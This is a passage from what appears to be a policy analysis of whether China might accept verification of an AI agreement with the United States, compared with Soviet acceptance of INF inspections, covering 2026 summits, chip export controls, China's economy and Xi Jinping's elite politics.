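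That last point comes closer to verification than anything in the official statements on the 2026 meetings. A penalty for failing to report is meaningless unless the other side can detect the failure, which would require at least shared records and probably a way to check them. But the article doesn't draw that conclusion, and the government can use a state-media account to test an idea without committing to it.

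### Shenzhen, and the missing November round

Xi and Trump met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The Chinese report's headline was that the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to draw up common safety rules for AI, according to Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026). Bessent went further, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports.

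The Chinese headline did not mention military decisions, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement Bessent described would work. The agreement would also be among the hardest to verify. Inspectors can count chips in a data centre, but to learn whether an officer weighed a targeting decision or merely pressed a button, they would need access to the armed forces' command systems, which neither government is likely to allow.

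It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. On 17 November, according to EconoTimes, the governments had still not announced a date. A week later, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, still referred to the next round as planned for November. Abiri suggested that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Officials may have met without publicity in the last days of the month, but if so, they had not published an outcome that would change China's position on the scale.

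| 2026 | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| May, Beijing | A dialogue on AI between the governments, of unspecified scope | Nothing in the White House summary; Bessent speaks of "AI protocols" to keep powerful models from non-state actors |
| September, Washington | An "AI Dialogue" and an incident channel | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", an incident channel and a new name for AI |
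| November, agenda for the next round | Risks and benefits of AI | Checks on advanced systems before release, human authority over important decisions, incident alerts |
| November, Shenzhen | AI should always remain under human control | Common safety rules; humans involved in military decisions that use AI |

Only the dialogue and the incident channel appear in both governments' written accounts. The more ambitious items come from American officials, mostly in speeches and remarks to reporters. Beijing may be leaving out concessions until it has settled the details, or Washington may be reporting hopes as agreements. It is safer not to count these items as agreed until Beijing confirms them.

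### The closest official wording

The Chinese government's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 comes closer to verification than any other official Chinese text. It calls on developers to build AI that people can review, monitor and trace, as an inspector would need, but it does not assign the reviewing to any foreign or international body. *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), from the state outlet China Economic Net, recommends that the two countries in the new dialogue share experience, assess risks jointly and build common mechanisms. These phrases could describe anything from a seminar to an inspection, so they are weak evidence of either willingness or refusal.

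### What the Chinese state inspects at home

China's government already examines AI companies more closely than most governments do. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative model that could influence opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 such services.

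Under the technical requirements published in 2024, a company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, then draw at least 1,000 of them and show that the model gives acceptable answers to 90 per cent. It must also check samples of its training data by hand. Officials run their own tests, sometimes in person. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that a team from the regulator had conducted its audit in the company's conference room.

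The measures also give officials a right that foreign inspectors would want. If officials ask, the company must explain where its training data came from, how much there is, how its staff labelled it and how the algorithm works, and must provide technical help. The officials must keep trade secrets confidential.

The system has two big gaps for the purposes of an AI treaty. It mainly regulates the content of a model's answers, and the first category of risk on its list is content that violates "core socialist values". The measures also do not apply to models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China. A laboratory could therefore train a very powerful model and use it internally without registering it under these rules, which is the case that most worries people who propose limits on training.

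Beijing may close some of these gaps. The government has had a general AI law in its legislative plans since 2023. On 3 November 2026 the state economic planning agency announced it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the news site ifeng reported. Standards that covered training as well as release would give Chinese officials a reason to record large training runs. The minister of state security has also called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, according to the Associated Press.

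### Why domestic inspection is not consent

A government gains control over its companies by inspecting them, but gives some up if it admits foreign inspectors. The Soviet defence ministry kept its own inspectors inside weapons factories for decades, which did not make Moscow more willing to let Americans in. Tighter control at home can also make foreign access harder. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. The Ministry of State Security, which now wants a larger role in managing AI risks, also hunts foreign spies. Foreign inspectors would need exemptions from rules that the ministry helps enforce.

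China's leadership could still use domestic oversight as groundwork for verification. The INF inspectors began by checking each side's declared inventory, and a government can declare only what it knows it has. China already has officials who know how to question AI developers, companies that are used to answering them, and a legal duty of confidentiality that a treaty could copy. It would mostly need to add a record of chips and large training runs. Exchanging those records with the United States would be level 3.

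### Level 2 on paper

China has agreed in writing to warn the United States of AI incidents, so it has formally reached level 2. But without published thresholds, staff or procedures, its practice is closer to level 1, talks. The speed of recent progress could be a reason for hope. At the start of 2026 the two governments had not formally discussed AI risks for more than a year and a half, and by the end of September they had announced both a dialogue and an incident channel.

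CCTV compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington, but the hotline's history gives little reason to expect inspections soon. Soviet and American representatives signed the hotline agreement in Geneva in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their leaders communicated. The hotline opened in August, a month after Khrushchev had refused even a single inspection, and Soviet negotiators did not accept inspectors until 23 years later, in Stockholm.

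## Economic strain, then and now

When Gorbachev took office, the Soviet economy was slowing and the military consumed a large share of its output. China in 2026 is growing faster and spends a much smaller share on its military. But it lacks advanced chips, and the United States controls much of the supply.

### The Soviet economy in the 1980s

The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) estimated that Soviet output grew by about 2 per cent a year in the first half of the 1980s, down from around 5 per cent in the 1960s. The official Soviet figure for the early 1980s was above 3 per cent.

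Estimates of Soviet military spending range from under 3 per cent of output to 20 per cent. The lowest comes from the published defence budget, about 19 billion roubles in 1985, which left out most spending on weapons and research. In 1989 Gorbachev's government released a fuller figure of 77 billion roubles, or roughly 9 per cent. The CIA estimated 15 to 17 per cent for the mid-1980s by counting troops and weapons and adding up what each would cost. Gorbachev wrote in his memoirs that the true share was 20 per cent. The figures differ partly because they cover different things, and partly because the state could set whatever price it liked for a tank. Estimates of the size of the Soviet economy also differed, and if it was smaller than the CIA thought, military spending took up a larger share of it.

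Then the price of oil collapsed, from nearly $30 a barrel in late 1985 to around $10 the following summer. Oil and gas brought in more than half of Moscow's hard currency. Yegor Gaidar, who led Russia's economic reforms in 1992, later put the loss at about $20 billion a year. That looks too high, since all Soviet hard-currency exports had been worth only about $30 billion a year. The collapse cannot explain the January 1986 promise of inspections, which the General Staff had drafted the summer before, but it may have influenced later decisions.

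Soviet generals also worried about falling behind in computers. In the early 1980s Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, Akhromeyev's predecessor as chief of the General Staff, told the American journalist Leslie Gelb that modern military power depended on computers. American children played with them, he said, while the Soviet Defence Ministry did not have one in every office.

### China's economy in 2026

China's output grew by 4.6 per cent in the first nine months of 2026, according to official figures (中国网, 2026, *国家统计局：前三季度国内生产总值1071071亿元，同比增长4.6%*). That is within the government's target of about 4.5 to 5 per cent (Li, 2026, *China’s GDP expands 4.6% year-on-year in the first nine months of 2026*). But the same release shows investment in buildings, equipment and infrastructure down 7.2 per cent, and property investment down by a fifth. Some outside economists distrust the headline growth figure.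 Rhodium Group, an American research firm, put growth in 2024 at no more than 2.8 per cent, compared with the official 5 per cent.

Exports are making up for weak demand at home. They rose 35.2 per cent in October from a year earlier, and EconoTimes' *China’s October Exports Jump 35.2% as Household Demand Stays Weak* (2026) puts the trade surplus for the first ten months at $1.04 trillion. Much of the increase comes from AI data centres being built around the world. Chip exports grew by 137 per cent in October, to $39.59 billion, according to Global Times' *China's foreign trade rises 20% in first 10 months of 2026* (2026).

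Local governments have heavy debts, many of them owed by companies they set up to borrow on their behalf. In November 2024 the finance ministry put this hidden debt at 14.3 trillion yuan, while the International Monetary Fund (IMF), using a wider definition, has estimated about 60 trillion. Youth unemployment was 18.9 per cent in August 2025. EconoTimes reports that it peaked again in August 2026 and has since eased.

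China differs most from the Soviet Union in defence spending. Its official defence budget for 2025 was about 1.3 per cent of output. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which includes items the budget leaves out, estimated 1.7 per cent for 2024. The Pentagon estimates that China spends 40 to 90 per cent more than it announces, which would make the share 2.4 per cent at most.

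China is also much closer to the United States in AI than the Soviet Union was in computing. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* measures the American lead in frontier models in months.

| Measure | Soviet Union, about 1980–87 | China, latest figures | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | About 2% a year; over 3% officially | 4.6%, January–September 2026 | CIA; 中国网 |
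| Defence, share of output | 15–17%; other estimates from under 3% to 20% | 1.3% officially; up to about 2.4% | CIA, Gorbachev; SIPRI, Pentagon |
| Export income | Oil price down by about two-thirds in 1986 | Exports up 35.2% in October 2026 | Gaidar; EconoTimes |
| Prices | Set by the state, with shortages | Consumer prices up 0.9%, factory prices up 5.0%, September 2026 | 中国网 |
| Property | No property market | Investment down 20.6%, value of new homes sold down 13.9%, January–September 2026 | 中国网 |
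| Local debt | Nothing comparable | 14.3 trillion yuan hidden; about 60 trillion on a wider definition | Finance ministry; IMF |
| Youth unemployment | Officially none | 18.9% in August 2025; eased after a peak in August 2026 | Official statistics; EconoTimes |
| Technology gap | Far behind in computers | Months behind in AI models, further behind in chips | Ogarkov; CSIS |

### How strain led to inspectors in Moscow

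Historians disagree about how much the economy mattered, but those who stress it make a plausible argument. The Soviet Union could not afford the arms race, but it would give up weapons only if the United States did the same, so it needed treaties. The United States would not sign without verification, and satellites could not check everything, so Moscow had to let inspectors in.

Each step in that argument is weaker than it looks. Gorbachev could cut forces without a treaty, and in December 1988 he announced a unilateral cut of 500,000 Soviet troops. The INF Treaty saved little money, because Moscow had already paid for the SS-20s it destroyed.

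Gorbachev feared the cost of the next round of the arms race. According to notes by his adviser Chernyaev, he told the Politburo in October 1986, days before he met Reagan at Reykjavik, that without concessions the Soviet Union would be drawn into one it would lose, because it was already at the limit of its strength. A treaty could prevent future arms spending, and inspections were cheap by comparison.

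### Why the chain is weaker in China

China's leaders have no military burden comparable to the Soviet Union's to escape. Even by the Pentagon's highest estimate, the share of China's economy spent on the military is about one-sixth of the CIA's estimate for the Soviet Union.

AI also earns China money, which missiles never did for the Soviet Union. Xinhua's *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026) reports an official estimate that "new growth drivers", which include advanced manufacturing and other new industries, supplied more than 40 per cent of growth in the first nine months of 2026. That category is much wider than AI, and a treaty would probably restrict only the largest training runs, so most of this growth could continue. But a leader who wanted to relieve the economy would be unlikely to start by slowing one of the few parts that is doing well.

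China might still come to share Gorbachev's fear of the next round. In May, The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* reported that five American companies had committed more than $650 billion to AI infrastructure for 2026. To match that, China would have to spend about 3 per cent of its annual output, more than twice its official defence budget. A Chinese leader who concluded that the country had to match it but could not would be in something like Gorbachev's position. There is little sign of that so far. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the Americans while spending much less, which gives Beijing a reason to think it can keep up.

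### The chip shortage

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Chinese companies have responded by buying domestic chips, renting computing power abroad and, in some cases, smuggling in restricted chips.

Domestic chips sell as fast as companies can make them. In August Huawei's Ascend 910C was sold out, though it could not fully replace Nvidia's H200 (Liang, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, 2026). By September Huawei had raised the price of its newer Ascend 950DT card by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000 (China Economic Review, *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits*, 2026).

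The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor to feed it data quickly. Downing (2026) writes in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company makes it in volume yet, although Huawei is shipping some without saying who makes it. Tom's Hardware reports in *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* that analysts expect domestic products to supply 90 per cent of the Chinese market for AI chips. But a large market share is weak evidence that there are enough chips, especially when foreign chips can barely get in.

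China has filled part of the gap by renting computing power abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from overseas data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7 per cent from smuggling, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). The US government is now trying to close off both sources.

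### What the two governments did about chips in 2026

In January the US Commerce Department began to consider sales to China of the H200, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip, case by case. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), a notice from the department's export control bureau, required that Chinese buyers adopt procedures for screening their customers and that an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips.

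Shortly before the May summit, Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but no chips had arrived. The Party had restricted purchases, according to CSIS. Lee told DigiChina that officials were arguing about whether the chips would deepen China's dependence on American technology. The American trade representative said the two sides did not discuss chip controls at the summit.

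Beijing relented in July, planning to permit limited purchases of Nvidia H200 chips to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" (Feng, *Game-changer?*, 2026) while keeping self-sufficiency as the goal. Companies had to tell the government how many chips they wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. But Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which does not have the electricity to run them.

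In mid-November, days before Trump flew to Shenzhen, Washington moved to restrict the renting of computing power to Chinese companies. Under the new rule, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. That equals about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly 1 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate for the Horinger complex. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above this level have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

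On 17 November Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop selling the H200 in China (Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026)). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later but did not settle the dispute over chips. Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive earlier that month, returned to the job on 23 November. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) describes him in early December as standing firm on selling to China, so the halt may not last.

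China's Commerce Ministry said the November rule broke the understandings between the two leaders, and threatened countermeasures. But on 24 November it extended its pause on a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The pause now runs to 10 January, when other parts of the trade truce also expire.

### Could inspections buy chips?

Since China wants chips and the United States wants assurance, China could let inspectors into data centres that use American chips, and Washington could license more of them in return. Neither government has publicly proposed this.

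Beijing has accepted American inspections on a smaller scale when refusing would have threatened Chinese companies' access to American technology or capital. The US Commerce Department sends officials to check how foreign companies use American technology, and puts companies it cannot check on a list that makes it harder for them to buy that technology. In 2022 it threatened harsher restrictions where a host government prevented the visits. China's Commerce Ministry then cooperated, and in August 2023 Washington took 27 Chinese companies and institutions off the list. Beijing also agreed in 2022 to let American inspectors examine company audits, when Chinese companies risked losing their place on American stock exchanges.

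The pressure to make such a deal is growing. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls". The US Treasury's involvement in both subjects also helps. Treasury Secretary Bessent has been Washington's main spokesman on the AI dialogue, and according to BIS (2026), his department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule.

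But the H200 episode suggests that Beijing wants chips less than the shortage implies. The ten companies could have bought 750,000 chips between them, and Beijing was considering allowing about a quarter of that. It hesitated for six months, even though the deal did not require any Americans to enter Chinese data centres. In July 2025 the Chinese internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in an earlier chip, after American lawmakers had proposed that exported chips should report their location. If Beijing regards location reporting as a threat, it will probably object more strongly to on-site inspectors.

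Beijing can offer Washington concessions other than AI inspections. China makes 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, and The Straits Times credits the country's mineral controls with helping to make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war. On the day China extended its pause on the minerals ban, a Chinese airline agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets. Supplying minerals and buying aircraft does not expose China's AI, and Beijing can stop doing either if Washington goes back on its word.

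China could not take back what inspectors had learned about a site, but Washington could revoke a chip licence granted in exchange for inspections. Washington opened the H200 trade in January and tightened the rules on rented compute in November, so a Chinese negotiator would have good reason to doubt that such a licence would still be valid a year later. The two governments could reduce this problem by exchanging access in stages, with each new batch of chips following a completed round of visits, but neither could prevent a future president from ending the arrangement.

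Inspectors who visited only sites with American chips would also miss the data centres running Huawei's, which supply a growing share of China's compute. If only China had to open its data centres, the arrangement would not be reciprocal and so would not count as a turn. The Soviet case offers no precedent for such a trade either. Western governments still restricted exports of advanced computers to communist countries while the INF inspections were under way, and the committee that coordinated the controls outlasted the Soviet Union.

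### Partly present

China is under some economic strain, but it lacks the military burden that gave Gorbachev a reason to seek arms treaties. Property, local debt and weak demand are serious problems, but an AI agreement would not relieve any of them. Washington could offer relief from the chip shortage, though so far the shortage has pushed Beijing more towards making its own chips than towards opening its data centres.

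The case would be stronger if Chinese spending on AI data centres approached 3 per cent of output while Chinese models still fell a year or more behind, because the fear of losing the next round would then start to resemble Gorbachev's. A long fall in exports would also strengthen it, because exports keep growth near its target. So would a large increase in the number of H200s that Beijing allows, from under 200,000 towards the 750,000 that Washington had cleared, since it would show that the need for compute had overcome the fear of dependence. After 17 February, it should also become clearer how much of the third of its compute that China rented has been lost.

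Chinese production of high-bandwidth memory would weaken this condition. Once a Chinese company can make the memory in volume, Huawei and its rivals can produce many more complete AI chips, and the American offer loses much of its value. If that happens before the two governments begin to talk about verification, the condition will be almost absent.

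## Who leads, and who could say no

Three Soviet leaders died within 28 months: Leonid Brezhnev in November 1982, Yuri Andropov in February 1984 and Konstantin Chernenko in March 1985. The Politburo then chose Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54, nineteen years younger than Chernenko. China has had the same leader since 2012. Xi Jinping is 73, has no obvious successor, and will probably begin another five-year term in 2027.

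### How Gorbachev dealt with the people in his way

Andrei Gromyko, foreign minister since 1957, was the man best placed to block a new arms policy. In March 1985 he proposed Gorbachev to the Politburo as leader. Less than four months later Gorbachev made him head of state, a largely ceremonial job, and gave the Foreign Ministry to Eduard Shevardnadze. Gromyko kept his Politburo seat until 1988 and could still argue against concessions there, but he no longer wrote the negotiators' instructions.

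That same week Grigory Romanov, a rival who supervised the arms industry for the Party, retired, officially for health reasons. Nikolai Tikhonov, the 80-year-old prime minister, retired in September. By the end of the Party congress of early 1986, about two-fifths of the full members of the Central Committee, the Party's wider assembly of senior officials, were new.

The armed forces had already lost their strongest advocate. Dmitry Ustinov, a defence minister with a full vote in the Politburo, died in December 1984, and his successor, Sergei Sokolov, was only ever a non-voting member. Nobody from the Defence Ministry had a vote when the Politburo decided on Stockholm and the INF Treaty.

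Gorbachev used an air defence failure to remove Sokolov, his defence minister. On 28 May 1987 Mathias Rust, an 18-year-old West German, landed a plane beside Red Square, and two days later Sokolov and the head of air defence, Alexander Koldunov, lost their jobs. The official reason was negligence in air defence, not arms control, although Sokolov had been fighting the missile treaty only weeks before. Gorbachev passed over more senior officers to appoint Dmitry Yazov in Sokolov's place.

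Gorbachev kept Viktor Chebrikov, the KGB chief he had inherited, until October 1988, three months after the first INF inspections. Yazov and Vladimir Kryuchkov, who succeeded Chebrikov, were Gorbachev's own appointees, but both joined the failed coup against him in August 1991.

Generals who lost an argument could also undermine the decision. Before Moscow signed a 1990 treaty limiting tanks and artillery in Europe, the army moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply. It then tried to exempt several divisions by assigning them to the navy.

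### Xi before the 2027 congress

Xi leads both the Party and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. He broke with custom by taking a third term as Party leader in 2022. He has not indicated whether he will seek a fourth at the Party congress in the second half of 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026), but few analysts doubt that he will. Wu (2025), in *The Dictator's Dilemma toward the 21st Party Congress*, calls it unrealistic to expect anything else. A fourth term would run to 2032, when Xi will be 79.

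The seven men on the Politburo Standing Committee, China's top decision-making body, have served together since 2022. The table gives the posts that the Congressional Research Service lists for them, in order of rank.

| Member | Main post | Connection with AI inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | Party leader, head of the military commission, president | Would make the decision |
| Li Qiang | Premier | Runs the ministries; proposed the World AI Cooperation Organisation |
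| Zhao Leji | Head of the legislature | The legislature's standing committee ratifies treaties |
| Wang Huning | Head of the main political advisory body | No direct role |
| Cai Qi | Head of the Party's General Office and Secretariat | Manages much of what reaches Xi's desk |
| Ding Xuexiang | Senior vice premier | Has spoken abroad about AI risk |
| Li Xi | Head of the Party's discipline commission | Investigates officials, including those who would deal with foreigners |

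By an informal rule, members who are 68 or older at a congress retire. Under that rule, everyone on the Standing Committee except Ding would have to retire in 2027, according to Czin (2025) in *Plotting the Course to Xi’s Fourth Term*. He expects Xi to bend the rule for some of his allies, as he did in 2022. Even so, China may get a new generation of senior officials in 2027 under the same leader, whereas in Moscow the new leader came first and chose the new officials.

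An heir to Xi would be identifiable by his posts. Czin looks for a younger civilian who sits on the Standing Committee and is also a vice-chairman of the military commission, because no successor lasts long without authority over the army. Xi held both positions before he took over, and nobody holds both now. Ding, who was born in 1962, has only the Standing Committee seat. He is still worth watching because he told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that disorderly competition over AI was a danger everyone could see coming. Xi also has a reason to delay naming a successor. Neil Thomas of the Asia Society told the New York Times, in an article carried by Deccan Herald, that it is very hard to signal a successor without undermining one's own power.

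### The removal of the generals

The military commission had seven members in 2022. Xi removed the defence minister, Li Shangfu, in October 2023, and four more members had been purged by January 2026, according to the Asia Society's *IBB Elite Politics* (2026). The Week's *China's ruling party consolidates Xi's 'core' leadership* (2025) gives the official reasons for the October 2025 expulsions, and Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) gives those for the two most recent purges.

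| Officer | Post | Removal | Official reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miao Hua | Commission member, head of political work | Lost his post in November 2024; expelled in October 2025 | Corruption, violations of discipline, work-related crimes |
| He Weidong | Vice-chairman, Politburo member | Expelled in October 2025 | Corruption, violations of discipline, work-related crimes |
| Zhang Youxia | Senior vice-chairman, Politburo member | Investigation announced on 24 January 2026; expelled on 21 September | Serious violations of discipline and law |
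| Liu Zhenli | Commission member, chief of the joint staff | Investigation announced on 24 January 2026; expelled on 21 September | Serious violations of discipline and law |

The authorities said publicly in September that the last two cases involved "exceptionally large sums of money" (CNA, *China expels generals accused of graft from Communist Party*, 2026). But in January the army's own newspaper had accused Zhang and Liu of fuelling problems that threatened the Party's absolute leadership over the armed forces (ThePrint, *Top General Zhang Youxia threatened Chinese Communist Party’s leadership over military*). Outsiders can't tell whether the money or the political accusation mattered more.

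In late October the Central Committee confirmed 33 expulsions, a record. Only 162 full members attended, compared with the 205 elected in 2022. According to Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026), the leadership had removed "serious dangers" hidden in the Party, the state and the military. The committee also gave a Politburo seat to Zhang Shengmin, the last remaining vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, who made his career investigating other officers. ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) describes him as the commission's only member besides Xi, but IANS's *Empty seats at China’s plenum hint at how Xi will remake elite* (2026) counts three filled posts besides Xi's.

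These removals could be a sign of weakness, but it seems more likely that Xi had become strong enough to remove even an old family ally, Zhang Youxia. In August 2025 Czin argued that Xi's purges showed strength because they had spared his oldest associates, and that he would worry about Xi's position if members of that inner circle began to fall. He counted Zhang among them because his father and Xi's had served together in the civil war. Five months later Zhang was under investigation. By Czin's test Xi was in trouble, but the Politburo approved Zhang's expulsion, the Central Committee confirmed it, and nobody on the Standing Committee has lost his place.

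### Does a turn need a new leader?

The same Soviet institutions that refused inspectors under Brezhnev, Andropov and Chernenko accepted them under Gorbachev, which suggests that a change of leader can matter. Xi is personally identified with China's current course, including the security doctrine that makes data and technology matters of state security. Czin expects him to keep to the policies of his first two terms, with Taiwan the most likely exception. A crisis over Taiwan would be unlikely to help an AI agreement.

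China's own history counts against a strict version of this view, because it shows that an old and dominant leader can change course when he sees a larger danger elsewhere. Mao Zedong was 78 and had ruled for more than two decades when he received President Nixon in February 1972, after years of treating the United States as a chief enemy. Five months earlier, his designated successor, the defence minister Lin Biao, had died in a plane crash while fleeing the country. Historians disagree about whether Lin had opposed the opening to the United States, and Henry Kissinger had already visited Beijing in secret before the crash. Mao acted mostly out of fear of the Soviet Union, whose troops had fought Chinese troops on the border in 1969.

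The opposite view is that Xi could simply order inspections. Wu's *Changes of Factional Dynamics under Xi Jinping* explains the purges using Aristotle's distinction between oligarchy, rule by a small group, and tyranny, rule by one man, and treats Xi's China as one-man rule. The Soviet leadership of 1985 was an oligarchy in this sense. Gorbachev needed the agreement of colleagues who had not chosen him for his views on arms control, and he had to outmanoeuvre the General Staff over Stockholm. Xi's colleagues owe him their careers, and much of his high command is missing. CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reports that acting or unconfirmed officers appear to fill many senior posts. An officer waiting for confirmation is unlikely to lead opposition to Xi.

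### What Xi's reversals show

The end of zero-Covid is the best test, because Xi had staked his reputation on the policy. State media credited him with personally commanding the campaign of mass testing, lockdowns and quarantine, and he defended it at the Party congress on 16 October 2022. In the weeks that followed, the Omicron variant spread beyond control in several cities while local governments were running short of money. The government began to loosen the rules on 11 November. A fire that killed ten people in Ürümqi on 24 November set off protests in many cities, and on 7 December the government abandoned most of the policy. The protests probably hastened a change that was already under way.

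The end of zero-Covid is good evidence that Xi can drop a policy closely associated with him, and that no ministry can stop him. It is weaker evidence that he could get inspections carried out. Ending zero-Covid mostly meant telling local officials to stop doing something they were glad to stop, and the government prepared badly for it. Many elderly people had not had a booster, and pharmacies ran out of fever medicine within days. Inspections would require agencies that dislike the policy to carry it out carefully for years.

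Two other cases involve foreign governments. In September 2020 Xi surprised most observers by telling the United Nations that China would become carbon neutral before 2060, a kind of promise Beijing had long avoided. Nothing had forced him, but the deadline was forty years away and China would report its own progress. In October 2025 Beijing announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. It suspended them three weeks later when Xi and Trump agreed to a truce, and Washington suspended a new export rule of its own in return. Xi can make an international promise unprompted, and he can trade a concession quickly if he gets something for it. He has not yet done either when it meant letting foreigners examine something his security services wanted to hide.

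Xi has more power than Gorbachev had to order a change of policy, but less visible reason to want one. Gorbachev also heard proposals from generals, diplomats and advisers with differing views. Someone in Beijing would have to suggest foreign inspectors to a leader who has just expelled 33 senior members of the Party, and few officials will do that before Xi hints that he would welcome it. The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *Corruption in the People's Liberation Army*, a US Air Force analysis, concludes that the purge has isolated him further from military advice. It removed the generals who might have objected to inspections, along with experienced officers who could have told him which sites were safe to open.

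The US Senate could also refuse, and Xi can't overrule it. A reciprocal agreement would open American data centres to Chinese inspectors, and if it were a treaty, two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve it.

### Who would have to carry out the order

An order from Xi would still pass through agencies with their own reasons to welcome it or drag their feet.

| Body | How it could obstruct | What could win it over |
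|---|---|---|
| Ministry of State Security | Declare sites or data secret; refuse clearances; investigate Chinese staff who talk to inspectors | Chinese inspectors inside American data centres |
| The army | Demand exemptions for military computing | A closer view of what the American armed forces might be building |
| Foreign Ministry | Insist on the United Nations as the forum and let talks drag on | Status, since it would lead or share in the negotiations |
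| Cyberspace Administration | Guard its control over the registration of models | A larger role, since its officials already question developers |
| National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency | Resist limits that slow investment; hold back figures | Its own need for records of data centres and their power supply |
| AI companies | Warn that American rivals will steal their methods; keep poor records | Chips and foreign customers |

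The state security ministry is the most likely opponent of inspections, and it has influence at the top. The Congressional Research Service notes that a former minister of state security, Chen Wenqing, heads the Party commission that oversees the ministry. Chen sits on the Politburo and is young enough to stay after 2027. The ministry would naturally object, as Khrushchev did, that inspection is a legal form of spying. But it might agree to inspections for the same reason, since China's own inspectors could spy on the other side.

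Foreign policy also has a strong advocate for now in Wang Yi, who sits on the Politburo and runs both the Foreign Ministry and the Party's foreign affairs office. Czin thinks this makes him the most powerful foreign policy official in a generation. But Wang is 73 and has no clear successor. Whoever follows him may matter as much as Shevardnadze did, even if they have as little diplomatic experience.

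The Chinese army's position depends on what an agreement covers. INF inspectors went to missile bases, so Soviet generals were defending their own facilities. AI inspectors could start with commercial data centres and skip military sites. That would make the agreement easier to accept but much weaker, because either government could move a banned training run to a military site. Negotiators would eventually have to decide whether to include those sites, which the generals would resist but the other side would need in order to trust the treaty.

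The planning agency and the cyberspace regulator are less likely to oppose inspections, but the regulator is used to checking chatbots' answers and would have to learn to audit chips.

Chinese companies have no veto over inspections. Beijing showed its power over them in November 2020, when it halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Jack Ma's payments company, two days before trading was due to begin. AI companies' help would still matter, because only their engineers can explain what a log of chip activity means. Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so they have less to lose from an inspector seeing those weights. They would worry more about training methods, customer data and unreleased models.

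### Three successions, and what each means by 2032

Xi will most likely stay in power. He alone would then still decide on inspections until 2032, and his decision would depend on whether he came to see American AI, or AI itself, as a danger that China could not handle on its own. His officials will probably focus mostly on the party congress until late 2027. That would leave Xi and Trump about 14 months to conclude a major agreement before Trump leaves office in January 2029, roughly the time between the Reykjavik summit and the signing of the INF Treaty. But AI negotiations that began only after the congress would take longer, because Gorbachev and Reagan were building on years of missile talks. If Xi stays, a modest agreement, such as one to exchange declarations, looks much more feasible than one to allow visits to data centres, though a frightening AI accident could quickly change that.

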